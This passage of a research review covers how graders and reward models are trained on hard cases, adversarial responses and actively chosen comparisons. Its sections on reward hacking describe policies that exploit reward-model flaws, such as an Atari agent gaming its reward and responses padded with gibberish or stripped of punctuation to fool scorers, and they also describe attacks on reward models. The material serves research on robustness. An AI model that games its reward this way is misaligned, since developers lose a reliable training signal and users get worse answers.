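| Quarter with the most reliable "correct" labels | 62.8% |
| Quarter favouring both a mix and reliable labels | 65.5% |

Even the noisy hard cases beat a random sample, probably because mistakes are scarce in the full dataset. Only 3.6% of steps in the random quarter carried a "wrong" label, compared with 12.6% in the quarter with the fewest successful continuations. The best selection rule gives each solution this score:

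(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

Here p is the share of steps labelled correct, and R is the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. A solution with four of its five steps labelled correct scores 0.126 if R is 0.6, but only 0.021 if R is 0.1. A solution with every step labelled correct and an R of 0.9 scores 0.045, so it ranks above the unreliable mixed solution but below the reliable one.

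Li and colleagues also had the graders choose the best of 16 ordinary solutions on four benchmarks. The grader trained on data picked by the best selection rule beat the one trained on a random quarter of the data on all four, by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. It also beat the grader trained on the full dataset each time, so selection did not worsen performance in ordinary use here.

The advantage was smaller when the graders trained on more of the data. With a different base model, selection led by 10.9 points at 5% of the data, but by only 0.5 points at 50%. The rule also needs the step labels before it can choose, so it saves computing, but developers can't use it to decide which solutions to send to people for labelling.

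### Graders that reject too much

A general tilt towards harshness does matter when a grader has to accept or reject each solution, as it does when filtering training data or checking a proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes this problem in a grader for advanced proofs. Experts labelled about 2,000 proofs, many of them chosen because the grader's verdicts on them were uncertain. According to the paper, training directly on this mix can bias a grader towards rejecting proofs, including many correct ones.

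The remedy was to add correct proofs that resembled the flawed ones. Language models revised the flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, stronger models checked the repairs, and those that passed became correct examples in the training data. The grader could then no longer infer the label from a proof's style or subject, so it had to find the actual mistake. This is similar to supplementing red-team data with safe questions that look harmful.

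In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) took a simpler precaution. Over several rounds, experts labelled the solutions on which repeated runs of the grader disagreed most, plus a small share on which the runs agreed. The second group can reveal mistakes that the grader makes confidently, which labelling only the disagreements would miss.

The first stage of training hardly changed the grader's ability to tell flawed solutions from correct ones. Its F1 score on Wu and colleagues' test set was 75.5% before training and 75.4% after the first stage, then rose to 79.0% and finally 83.1%. That test set came from the same labelling effort, so it probably contains many hard cases. On ProcessBench, where the mistakes are easier to spot, the score rose from 91.1% to 93.8%. The grader therefore improved on easier solutions after training on labels for uncertain ones, but the main experiments had no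 control trained on randomly selected solutions.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Lightman and colleagues could tell that a solution was wrong before anyone read it, because they knew the correct final answer. Checking against that answer keeps label errors out of the selection. When Stacey and colleagues chose examples that a model appeared to get wrong, more than half of the labels they checked were doubtful. A wrong final answer is much firmer evidence of a mistake than a model's disagreement with a label, though automatic checking occasionally misgrades a solution. No similar check exists for whether a reply is tactful or a summary is useful.

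Even in mathematics, open-ended proofs have no final answer to check against a reference. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists Lightman and colleagues' dataset among those that do not cover such proofs, and trains its own grader on step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) instead has a model analyse each proof many times, then uses further runs to check whether the problems raised are real, which is easier than finding them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure entirely replaced human labelling.

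The convincing wrong solutions also came from the same language model that wrote the test samples. Selecting them changed how often the grader saw each kind of solution, but did not add kinds that the language model never produces. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a second model to turn correct steps into deceptive mistakes. They kept half of the training steps correct, taking these from reference solutions. The graders then helped four language models choose steps while solving problems, and the table compares the results with those of ReST-MCTS, a strong existing method for training graders.

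| Language model solving the problems | MATH500, ReST-MCTS | MATH500, deceptive mistakes | OlympiadBench, ReST-MCTS | OlympiadBench, deceptive mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.0% | 91.0% | 84.7% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.2% | 91.4% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.4% | 80.0% | 40.3% | 44.0% |

On MATH500, which resembles the problems that Juneja and colleagues used in training, the invented mistakes brought no gain and sometimes a small loss. They helped on the less familiar olympiad problems. The two methods differ in more than their choice of mistakes, so the small losses may have other causes.

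The grader's training data also included plenty of correct work. Lightman and colleagues reserved a fifth of the budget for the most convincing solutions that remained, partly to stop wrong answers from dominating the data. These solutions were not a random sample, but they could include correct ones. Step labels helped too, because a convincing wrong solution usually contains several sound steps before its first mistake, and a label on the whole solution would record only that it failed. In the human-labelled data, nearly three-quarters of the step labels were for correct steps even though six out of seven solutions were wrong, so a grader could not fit these labels by marking every step as a mistake.

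## Responses built to fool a reward model

Unlike mathematics problems, most requests to a chatbot have no final answer to check, so developers need another way to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents to search for a reward model's weaknesses, as a red team looks for holes in a company's security. The user would then review the failures and add them to the reward model's training data.

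In an experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues thought reward models could in principle be improved until such loopholes disappeared, but considered it an open question whether this would work in practice. They also warned that the extra failure cases might require more labelling than anyone could afford.

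Training an image classifier to resist adversarial pictures usually makes it less accurate on normal ones, and reward models may also lose accuracy this way. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models, which classify between 50% and 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, with a reference accuracy of 93.58% for ordinary training. Differences in architecture account for part of this gap. Adversarially trained image classifiers also usually learn from an altered version of every picture, whereas the first two systems described here add a limited number of failures to an otherwise unchanged dataset.

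### Adversarial responses as rejected examples

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-RM, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. The weaknesses they found differed between reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation.

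Adv-RM turns these responses into training data without human labels. It keeps the ones that cause unusually strong disagreement between the two reward models, pairs each with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and records the ordinary response as the better one. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then searched the new model for failures and repeated the procedure. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

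The experiment kept all the original data, so it tests adding edge cases, not replacing ordinary pairs with them. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

| Category | Standard training | With adversarial responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat-Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

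Accuracy on Chat, the category closest to everyday requests, fell by four comparisons out of 358. If the two reward models differed only on those four, chance alone would make all four go the same way one time in eight. The models probably differed on more, which would make the fall even weaker evidence of harm. Accuracy on Chat-Hard, where the worse response often looks good at first sight, rose by 13 comparisons out of 456, which may also be due to chance.

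The table is also less informative than it looks because Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to pick the models. They tested each reward model on it every ten steps during training and used the scores to choose which version to keep, so a version that had become worse on the benchmark was unlikely to appear in the results. If they picked the standard model in the same way, the comparison is fair. The table shows that training with adversarial responses can produce a reward model with good ordinary accuracy, but not how often it would do so if nobody checked the benchmark during training.

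The adversarial pairs plausibly did little harm, because the failures look so unlike normal responses. As in the two-slope example, a penalty for gibberish need not change the score of a response that contains none. Penalizing a feature that also occurs in normal responses would be riskier. For example, a one-word answer or a line of code may correctly have no full stop, but a reward model that had learned to penalize missing punctuation might give that response a lower score.

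Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspected that the reward model overfitted because the examples were too similar to one another. They varied the number of examples only when measuring policies, so it is unclear whether the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell too.

The main benefit of Adv-RM was that policy training stayed stable for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. In simulations, the best policy was only slightly better than the best one from standard training, but further training took much longer to degrade it. This matters for ordinary inputs because a policy that learns to exploit a flaw in the reward will produce the flawed responses as part of its normal output. However, the two rounds of search and retraining raised the total computing time to 672 GPU-hours,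 compared with 224 for standard training.

### Disagreement as a sign of quality

Adv-RM treats strong disagreement between reward models as a sign that a response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation where a large reward model replaced human judgement. They trained two smaller reward models on its preferences, changing only the random seed, and compared their disagreement on each response with the large model's score.

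The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for, so disagreement accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in quality among ordinary responses and 49% among adversarial ones.

Part of this contrast comes from how Adv-RM finds its responses. It searches for text that the first reward model scores above a threshold, and that model's scores were similar for the two sets. If the first model's scores vary little, disagreement mostly reflects how low the second model's score is. The strong correlation may therefore arise because the second model scored the adversarial responses accurately, not because disagreement itself indicates poor quality.

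Some developers train a policy on the reward minus a penalty for disagreement. The result for ordinary responses suggests that this penalty mostly adds noise until the policy starts to produce strange responses. It could also discourage good but unusual answers.

Disagreement can still be a sensible way to choose which responses people should label. If two reward models disagree about an excellent response, a label would correct the one that underrates it. But Adv-RM uses disagreement in place of a label, which is safe only when the disagreement is very large. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the method also misses any bad response that all the reward models overrate.

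### New versions of pairs the model already ranks correctly

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a system that starts from training pairs people have already compared. A language model, guided by the reward model's scores, rewrites the responses to produce good ones that score too low or bad ones that score too high. A new version counts as a reward model failure if its score reverses the order of the original pair.

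REFORM builds responses that fool the reward model for the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, which the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Such pairs have little further effect on training. But if a new version of a pair changes the reward gap from 3 to −1, so that the model ranks it incorrectly, the size of the loss gradient with respect to that gap rises from 0.05 to 0.73. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these pairs because earlier work had found that low-loss examples strongly influence what a reward model learns.

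The new versions enlarged the training data by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 for Anthropic's dataset and from 73,907 to 81,297 for BeaverTails. Failures made up about 9% of the final data, slightly less than the share of attacks in the last injury classifier's data. Pathmanathan and Huang then trained new reward models on the combined data. On average, these lost less accuracy than the originals when the test responses were padded or the harmful words in them were misspelled or repeated. They did slightly worse when the harmful words were in capitals.

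To measure ordinary accuracy, Pathmanathan and Huang used 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Original reward model | REFORM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63.28% | 62.69% | about 3 pairs fewer |
| BeaverTails | 68.75% | 67.01% | about 9 pairs fewer |

With 512 pairs, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is about two percentage points. If the two reward models had faced separate test sets, the standard error of the difference between them would be about three points, larger than either fall. They faced the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs that one model ranks correctly and the other does not affect the difference. If there are d such pairs out of n, then

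standard error of the difference ≈ √d / n

Pathmanathan and Huang do not report d, the number of pairs on which the models differed. If the models differed on 10% of the pairs, d would be 51 and the standard error 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the true change would then run from a fall of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1 on Anthropic's data, and from a fall of 4.5 to a gain of 1.0 on BeaverTails. The BeaverTails result would be statistically significant only if d were below about 20, or 4% of the pairs, which is unlikely for two networks trained separately.

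Across the combined datasets, the fall is 1.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.1 to a gain of 0.8 under the same assumption. This rules out a large loss but is consistent with either a small loss or none. Detecting a one-point fall with 80% probability would require about 7,800 pairs. In the version published in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang state that REFORM improves robustness without degrading ordinary reward quality, which is a stronger claim than these figures can establish.

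### Retraining compared with fine-tuning

Because fine-tuning takes less computing than retraining a reward model from scratch, Pathmanathan and Huang also fine-tuned the original BeaverTails model on the new failures alone, and the effect was much larger. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, about the same as guessing. The model judged 88 fewer of the 512 pairs correctly, a drop too large for sampling error to explain.

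The same procedure produced the failures in both cases, and retraining with them lowered accuracy by at most a few points. Keeping the ordinary pairs in the training data protected accuracy. Having learned from them earlier was not enough, and the two-slope model lost its ordinary preference in the same way when training continued on edge pairs alone.

REFORM's data may make this problem especially severe. It includes a new pair only if the reward model ranks it incorrectly, so in every new pair the response with the lower score is the better one. A model trained only on these pairs can fit them by reversing its old rankings. Ordinary pairs counteract this because the model already ranked most of them correctly. Keeping only the successful attacks did similar damage in Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering experiment.

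Pathmanathan and Huang tried to prevent the loss of accuracy with a penalty for changing the reward model's last internal layer during fine-tuning. Accuracy was still only 52.32%. They tested just one form of penalty, so a better one may exist. Mixing some of the original pairs into the fine-tuning data is another option they did not test.

### Whether the test pairs are ordinary

The unaltered pairs in these tests are ordinary only in that nobody altered them. REFORM's first dataset has the same number of training pairs as Anthropic's red-team data, so it probably consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Most BeaverTails questions also ask for something harmful. Neither test shows how REFORM affects a reward model's accuracy on everyday requests, such as for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet.

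Pathmanathan and Huang also used the BeaverTails rewards to train policies and to choose the best of 16 responses. Responses from the REFORM reward were as readable as those from the original reward and about as harmless, or slightly more so. A language model judged how harmful the responses were, so this result too is mainly about safety.

*ARES* (2026) tests a similar repair on a wider range of requests. After its reward model trained on adversarial safety data, the model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8% on a set of questions that a chatbot should refuse. Accuracy on RewardBench's Chat and Reasoning categories changed by less than half a percentage point.

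The repaired model averaged 97.6% in the Safety category. About a third of the comparisons in that category involve harmless questions that look dangerous, where a helpful answer should score higher than a refusal. With an average that high, the model cannot have preferred the refusal in many of them. This is encouraging after the problems with red-team data, although RewardBench has few such questions and they have been public for years.

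### Labels that nobody checked

Leike and colleagues expected the user to review every failure before adding it to the data. Adv-RM and REFORM avoid this review by relying on assumptions about which response is better. In Adv-RM, a strange response is assumed to be worse than an ordinary one. That is usually right, but an unusual response can be a creative solution. Leike and colleagues gave the example of move 37 in a match played by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human player would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

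Bukharin and colleagues asked four people to compare adversarial responses with ordinary ones, without saying where each came from. In attacks on three large reward models, they judged the adversarial response worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. In the rest, they found the two about equal or preferred the adversarial one. At these rates, up to about a fifth of the automatic labels in the training data would be wrong or doubtful, but the actual rate may differ because the training pairs came from attacks on smaller reward models.

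Random labelling mistakes do limited damage because they mostly shrink the gaps between scores, but mistakes that all favour the same kind of response can change which responses the reward model scores highest. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a test in which reward models were trained on 1,000 pairs that ranked harmful advice above sound advice on subjects such as medicine, money and home repairs. The models then also favoured harmful responses to open-ended questions unrelated to those subjects. The same amount of training on a harmless preference about politeness did not have this effect on unrelated questions.

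When a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The experiment was a worst case, because every label was wrong in the same direction and training included no ordinary pairs. Still, its 1,000 pairs are about as many as Adv-RM adds. The effect on ordinary inputs can depend more on what the model learns from the labels than on how many there are, so reviewing even a small sample of automatic labels may be worth the expense.

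### Training for consistent scores

Another way to make a reward model harder to fool is to require it to give similar scores to responses that mean the same thing. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench comparisons in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as adding typing errors, rephrasing the text or surrounding it with quotation marks. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some alterations pushed their accuracy below chance.

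As a remedy, Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for giving a response and its paraphrase different scores. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so the method needed no new human judgements. The table compares this method with standard training.

| Category | Unaltered, standard | Unaltered, with penalty | Altered, standard | Altered, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
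| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs clearly fell here, by an average of about 3.2 points over 2,985 comparisons, with each category weighted by its number of comparisons. That drop is more than three standard errors, even without counting the extra precision gained by using the same comparisons for both measurements.

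Accuracy on altered text rose in three categories but fell in Safety, from 75.3% to 73.1%. Accuracy on the unaltered Safety comparisons fell further, so the difference between the two narrowed from about 9 points to 6. A developer who tracked only that difference would have mistaken the result for better robustness.

The penalty probably lowers accuracy because it teaches the reward model to ignore wording. That is useful when the wording is irrelevant, but not when one reply is tactful and another gives the same information bluntly. Using paraphrases as extra training examples, without the penalty, reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs less in every category but also gave less protection against alterations.

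Some of the lost accuracy may have come from formatting cues rather than real ability. Wu and colleagues noticed that in RewardBench's mathematics comparisons, the better solution always puts its final answer in a box and the worse one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A model that stops relying on format would score lower on the original comparisons without getting worse at judging mathematics. This can't explain the fall in Safety, which was the largest.

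Policies benefited from the consistent reward model despite its lower accuracy. Responses produced with its help won up to 59% of head-to-head comparisons with responses produced using a standard reward model. This may be partly because removing a few exploitable cues matters more in policy training than ranking a few extra benchmark pairs correctly.

### Protection against one attack and not another

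Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared several kinds of adversarial training. They studied reward models along with two kinds of model that rank search results. Each kind of training used one type of alteration:

- **Random edits:** typing errors and repeated, missing or swapped words.
- **Guided swaps:** replacements chosen to raise the score.
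- **Internal changes:** small shifts in the numbers that represent each word inside the model.
- **Inserted sentences:** an unrelated sentence added to the response.
- **Paraphrases:** the same content in other words.

A final version combined the first four. For random edits, guided swaps and inserted sentences, the penalty applied only if the altered response scored higher than the original. This is a weaker requirement than making the two scores match, because the altered response could still score lower without penalty.

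Tamber and colleagues then attacked reward models with three billion parameters. They altered a rejected response for up to 512 steps, until it outscored the preferred one. They also counted how often inserting sentences into a good response raised its score. The table also gives ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a set of human preferences between chatbot responses.

| Training | RewardBench 2 | Human preferences | Random edits succeed | Natural-looking word swaps succeed | Inserted sentence raises score |
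|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.3% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 64.7% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Guided swaps | 64.8% | 61.5% | 73.7% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Internal changes | 65.8% | 60.9% | 89.0% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 65.8% | 61.0% | 85.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 64.6% | 60.7% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combination | 65.1% | 60.7% | 62.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

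Training on guided swaps protected reward models well against random edits but little against inserted sentences. Only models trained on inserted sentences learned to ignore them almost completely. Natural-looking word swaps, which none of the training methods used, still succeeded at least 96% of the time, but they took more steps against the combined model, an average of 83 compared with 49 against the standard one.

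Protecting the search-ranking models against one attack sometimes made them more vulnerable to another. For example, training one model on inserted sentences raised the success rate of random-edit attacks from 94.2% to 96.2%. A developer who fixes one weakness should therefore retest the others, as well as ordinary accuracy.

Paraphrase training helped very little here, although it had protected Wu and colleagues' reward models against many other alterations. Wu and colleagues made a fixed alteration to each comparison, while Tamber and colleagues kept searching until they fooled the reward model. A reward model can handle a typical typing error and still have a weakness that a long search will find.

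Reward models trained on very large amounts of preference data can still be fooled. Tamber and colleagues attacked three existing reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Random edits fooled the largest, which has eight billion parameters, 84% of the time, and the three-billion-parameter version 57.3% of the time.

For every method in the table, ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of standard training on both tests, although four of the six methods scored slightly lower on each. But Tamber and colleagues chose each method's strength by its loss on ordinary held-out pairs, and considered only strengths that gave a lower loss than standard training. As with Adv-RM, the results therefore show that someone who measures ordinary performance and tunes for it can find a harmless setting.

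The reward models with eight billion parameters give a cleaner test because their settings came from the smaller models and were not tuned again. With the combined training at medium strength, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.4% on RewardBench 2 and from 63.4% to 64.2% on human preferences. At high strength, accuracy was 70.3% on RewardBench 2 and 63.9% on human preferences. The only sign of harm was a slightly higher loss on ordinary held-out pairs at high strength, 0.158 compared with 0.157 for standard training.

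The combined training also improved the policies. A language model compared responses from policies trained with the larger reward models. Under the stronger of two penalties for moving away from the starting policy, it chose the policy from the medium-strength reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one from the standard reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. High-strength training worked about as well, even though its reward model was slightly less accurate than the medium-strength one on both tests. Policies trained with either the medium-strength or the high-strength reward model also stayed closer to the starting policy, which suggests that they exploited fewer flaws in the reward.

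## Choosing comparisons for language models against picking them at random

An algorithm can also choose among comparisons of normal replies to normal prompts, which can make up most of a chatbot's preference data. Comparisons the reward model is uncertain about might teach it more about ordinary inputs than the same number of random ones. Choosing comparisons by disagreement gave mixed results in control tasks. Selection improved mathematics graders, but in that setting developers could often identify a wrong solution from its final answer. For everyday prompts, the algorithm can usually rely only on the reward model's own uncertainty.

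### Reward models with the same blind spots

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested an algorithm for choosing comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People had already compared 92,858 pairs of summaries, and the algorithm could reveal 4,096 of their answers. At each step it looked at 16 random pairs and picked one.

Gleave and Irving tried three rules for choosing comparisons. One picked the pair whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%. Another picked the pair on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. The third, Thompson sampling, chose a member of the ensemble at random and picked the pair to which that member gave the highest reward. None of the rules produced significantly more accurate reward models than random choice did, either on held-out Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

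Selecting pairs on which reward models disagree should at least avoid close calls, so Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement predicted where the models were wrong. They trained one reward model on all the labels and used it in place of human raters, which gave them the true preference probability for every pair. They then trained ensembles on part of the data and compared disagreement with error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three models and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

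They suspected that the members of the ensemble were too alike. Each one started from the same pretrained language model, with a new final layer, and was trained on a random half of the labels. If the pretrained model handles a certain kind of post badly, all the members are likely to make the same mistakes on it, so they will not disagree. Networks trained from scratch, as in the early control experiments, have less in common. Fine-tuning a pretrained model needs far fewer labels than training from scratch, but it may also make disagreement a worse guide to which labels to collect.

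### Ten questions about the same break-up

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) tested the InfoGain rule described earlier, which they call BALD, on the same Reddit data. When they used it to choose comparisons in batches of 320, it did no better than random choice on held-out Reddit summaries.

The roughly 93,000 comparisons cover only about 14,000 posts, so each post comes with six or seven pairs of summaries. BALD scores each pair separately. If the reward model's predictions are uncertain for one post, all of that post's pairs may score highly and end up in the same batch, even though the first few labels might have removed most of the uncertainty. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some posts more than ten times. Retraining after every label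 would reduce the repetition, but it is impractical when many people label at once.

The remedy, BAL-PM, adds a term for variety:

score = InfoGain + β × variety of the selected prompts

A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts lie close together. The variety term estimates the entropy of the selected prompts from the distances between them. It is higher for a prompt with few neighbors and falls each time the algorithm selects a prompt nearby. With Melo and colleagues' settings, the first nearby selection lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by 0.003.

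Suppose three pairs about the same post each have an InfoGain of 0.100, and a pair about a different post has 0.095. Selecting by InfoGain alone would choose all three pairs about the first post before the pair about the second. With the variety term, the scores of the first post's two remaining pairs fall to 0.090 after the first selection, so the pair about the second post is chosen next, provided both posts lie in equally crowded areas.

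BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit preferences equally well, and 68% fewer for news summaries, which were not in the pool. With 24,000 labels, it matched a model trained on the full dataset. Melo and colleagues measured the average log-likelihood, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with its sign reversed. This measure would have shown the early damage in the one-slope example, which accuracy did not.

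This is good evidence that what a reward model learns from edge cases transfers to ordinary inputs. The chosen labels replaced random ones, the data included raters' disagreements, and the main test used the same kind of posts as the pool. Predictions for typical posts improved even though the variety term favours unusual prompts. Melo and colleagues warn that the term could favour nonsensical prompts if they are scattered widely enough to look varied.

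Removing either part of the score made the results worse, and replacing InfoGain with a preference for unpredictable outcomes made them much worse, probably because that preference favoured pairs on which people disagree. In such datasets, two raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

Some of the saving may be specific to this pool, because random selection also often picked posts that had already been covered. A developer with one comparison per prompt would have fewer repeats to avoid.

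### Near-ties that are still in doubt

Zhao and Jun instead combine how close a comparison is with how much the model still has to learn about it. Their reward model estimates the gap in reward between the two responses in each pair, with a confidence interval around the estimate. Many earlier methods select the pair with the widest interval for labeling. Zhao and Jun point out that a wide interval does not matter for ranking if it lies entirely on one side of zero, since it already indicates which response is better.

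Their simpler method asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

Here are three made-up pairs:

| Estimated gap | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | Widest interval |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Smallest estimated gap |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Most remaining uncertainty |

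The pair with a gap of 0.1 is the closest to a tie, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.15, so more labels would not change which response ranks higher. The interval for the last pair runs from −0.7 to 1.3, which includes zero, so it is not yet clear which response is better.

The advantage can be large when most comparisons are easy. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated comparisons, where every gap is 1 except one small gap, ε. A method that spreads its questions evenly needs a number of labels that grows as d/ε², while theirs needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 comparisons and a small gap of 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200.

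### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and Jun proved their main guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm, which plans how to divide the labels among the pairs. With high probability, it ranks every pair in the pool correctly. The main term in the number of labels it needs is

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of the maximum over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²

where the variance is for one label's worth of data and depends on how the algorithm divides its questions. A pair with a tenth of the gap needs an estimate with a hundredth of the variance. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower limit on the labels that any method with the same guarantee needs. Apart from logarithmic factors and fixed constants, the main term is at most 2.8 times this limit if no true gap exceeds 3, and at most 19 times if gaps reach 5.

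The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that some set of weights reproduces people's preferences exactly, so the model is well specified, as in the favourable case of the worked example. It also assumes there are no exact ties and covers only the pairs in the pool. After choosing its questions, the algorithm collects new answers to all of them and fits the final model to those answers, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. Few developers would pay for that second round, and Zhao and Jun left it out of their practical version.

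Ranking every pair correctly is also demanding. It takes about 20 labels on a single pair with a gap of 1 before the gap is twice its standard error, and about 1,600 if the gap is 0.1, although labels on related pairs can help. An accuracy score counts these two pairs equally, but a policy loses much less by choosing the worse response in the second pair.

### Results on Anthropic's data

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, choosing 50 comparisons at a time. They kept a small language model fixed and trained only a linear reward on top of it. Over 50 random splits of the data, their method was consistently more accurate on held-out pairs than random choice and four other active methods. Choosing the comparisons with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but eventually came close to their method's accuracy. D-optimal design, a classical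 method for making the estimated weights as precise as possible overall, started well but improved little.

Edge cases can distort a simple model such as a linear reward on fixed features, so the gain on a random sample of pairs is encouraging. But the sample mixes red-team conversations with everyday requests, so the result does not show how accurate the model is on everyday requests alone.

In a best-of-8 test, each reward model chose one of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models then scored the chosen responses. Both gave higher average scores to responses chosen using Zhao and Jun's method than to those chosen using any of the five alternatives, at all three label budgets. The lead was smallest over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun reported each lead as a share of the other method's gain over picking a response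 at random. If a random response scores 0, the alternative 1.0 and the new method 1.1, the improvement is 10%. This percentage can look large when the alternative gained little.

An experiment with artificial data shows that focusing on near-ties can neglect ordinary cases. Zhao and Jun created 60 easy pairs with large gaps, which differed from one another in many ways, and 40 hard pairs with gaps of 0.045 to 0.09, where a rater would pick the better response only 51% to 52% of the time. Selecting the pair with the smallest estimated gap put most of the labels on the hard pairs, which all involved the same combination of features. Those labels gave little information about the other features, and many easy pairs remained uncertain even after 20,000 labels. This method did much worse than the others, including random choice.

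The measure was the share of pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, so some of the easy pairs that fell short may still have been in the right order. But if ordinary inputs are mostly easy comparisons, selecting only close comparisons can leave the reward model with little information about them.

### Random choice when training the policy directly

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reaches the opposite conclusion about active selection. Oh and colleagues used an online version of DPO, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training and a judge compares some of them. Because DPO has no separate reward model, the experiment cannot show how selection affected the accuracy of a learned reward.

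Their selection rule has two stages. The first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, estimated as the average negative log-probability of sampled responses. The second picks the pairs with the largest difference in the reward that the DPO policy implies, which is nearly the opposite of asking about near-ties. When training starts, no response has become more or less likely yet, so every implied reward is zero and the second stage has no differences to use.

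Oh and colleagues trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5, and included Skywork, a stronger reward model, and Beaver, a safety-trained one. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. They also used seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to check whether the policy had kept its general capability.

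Random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy, and a lower one in the other 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs of each experiment. The table shows eight of the combinations, with changes in capability in percentage points.

| Prompts | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
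|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| General | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
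| General | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| General | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

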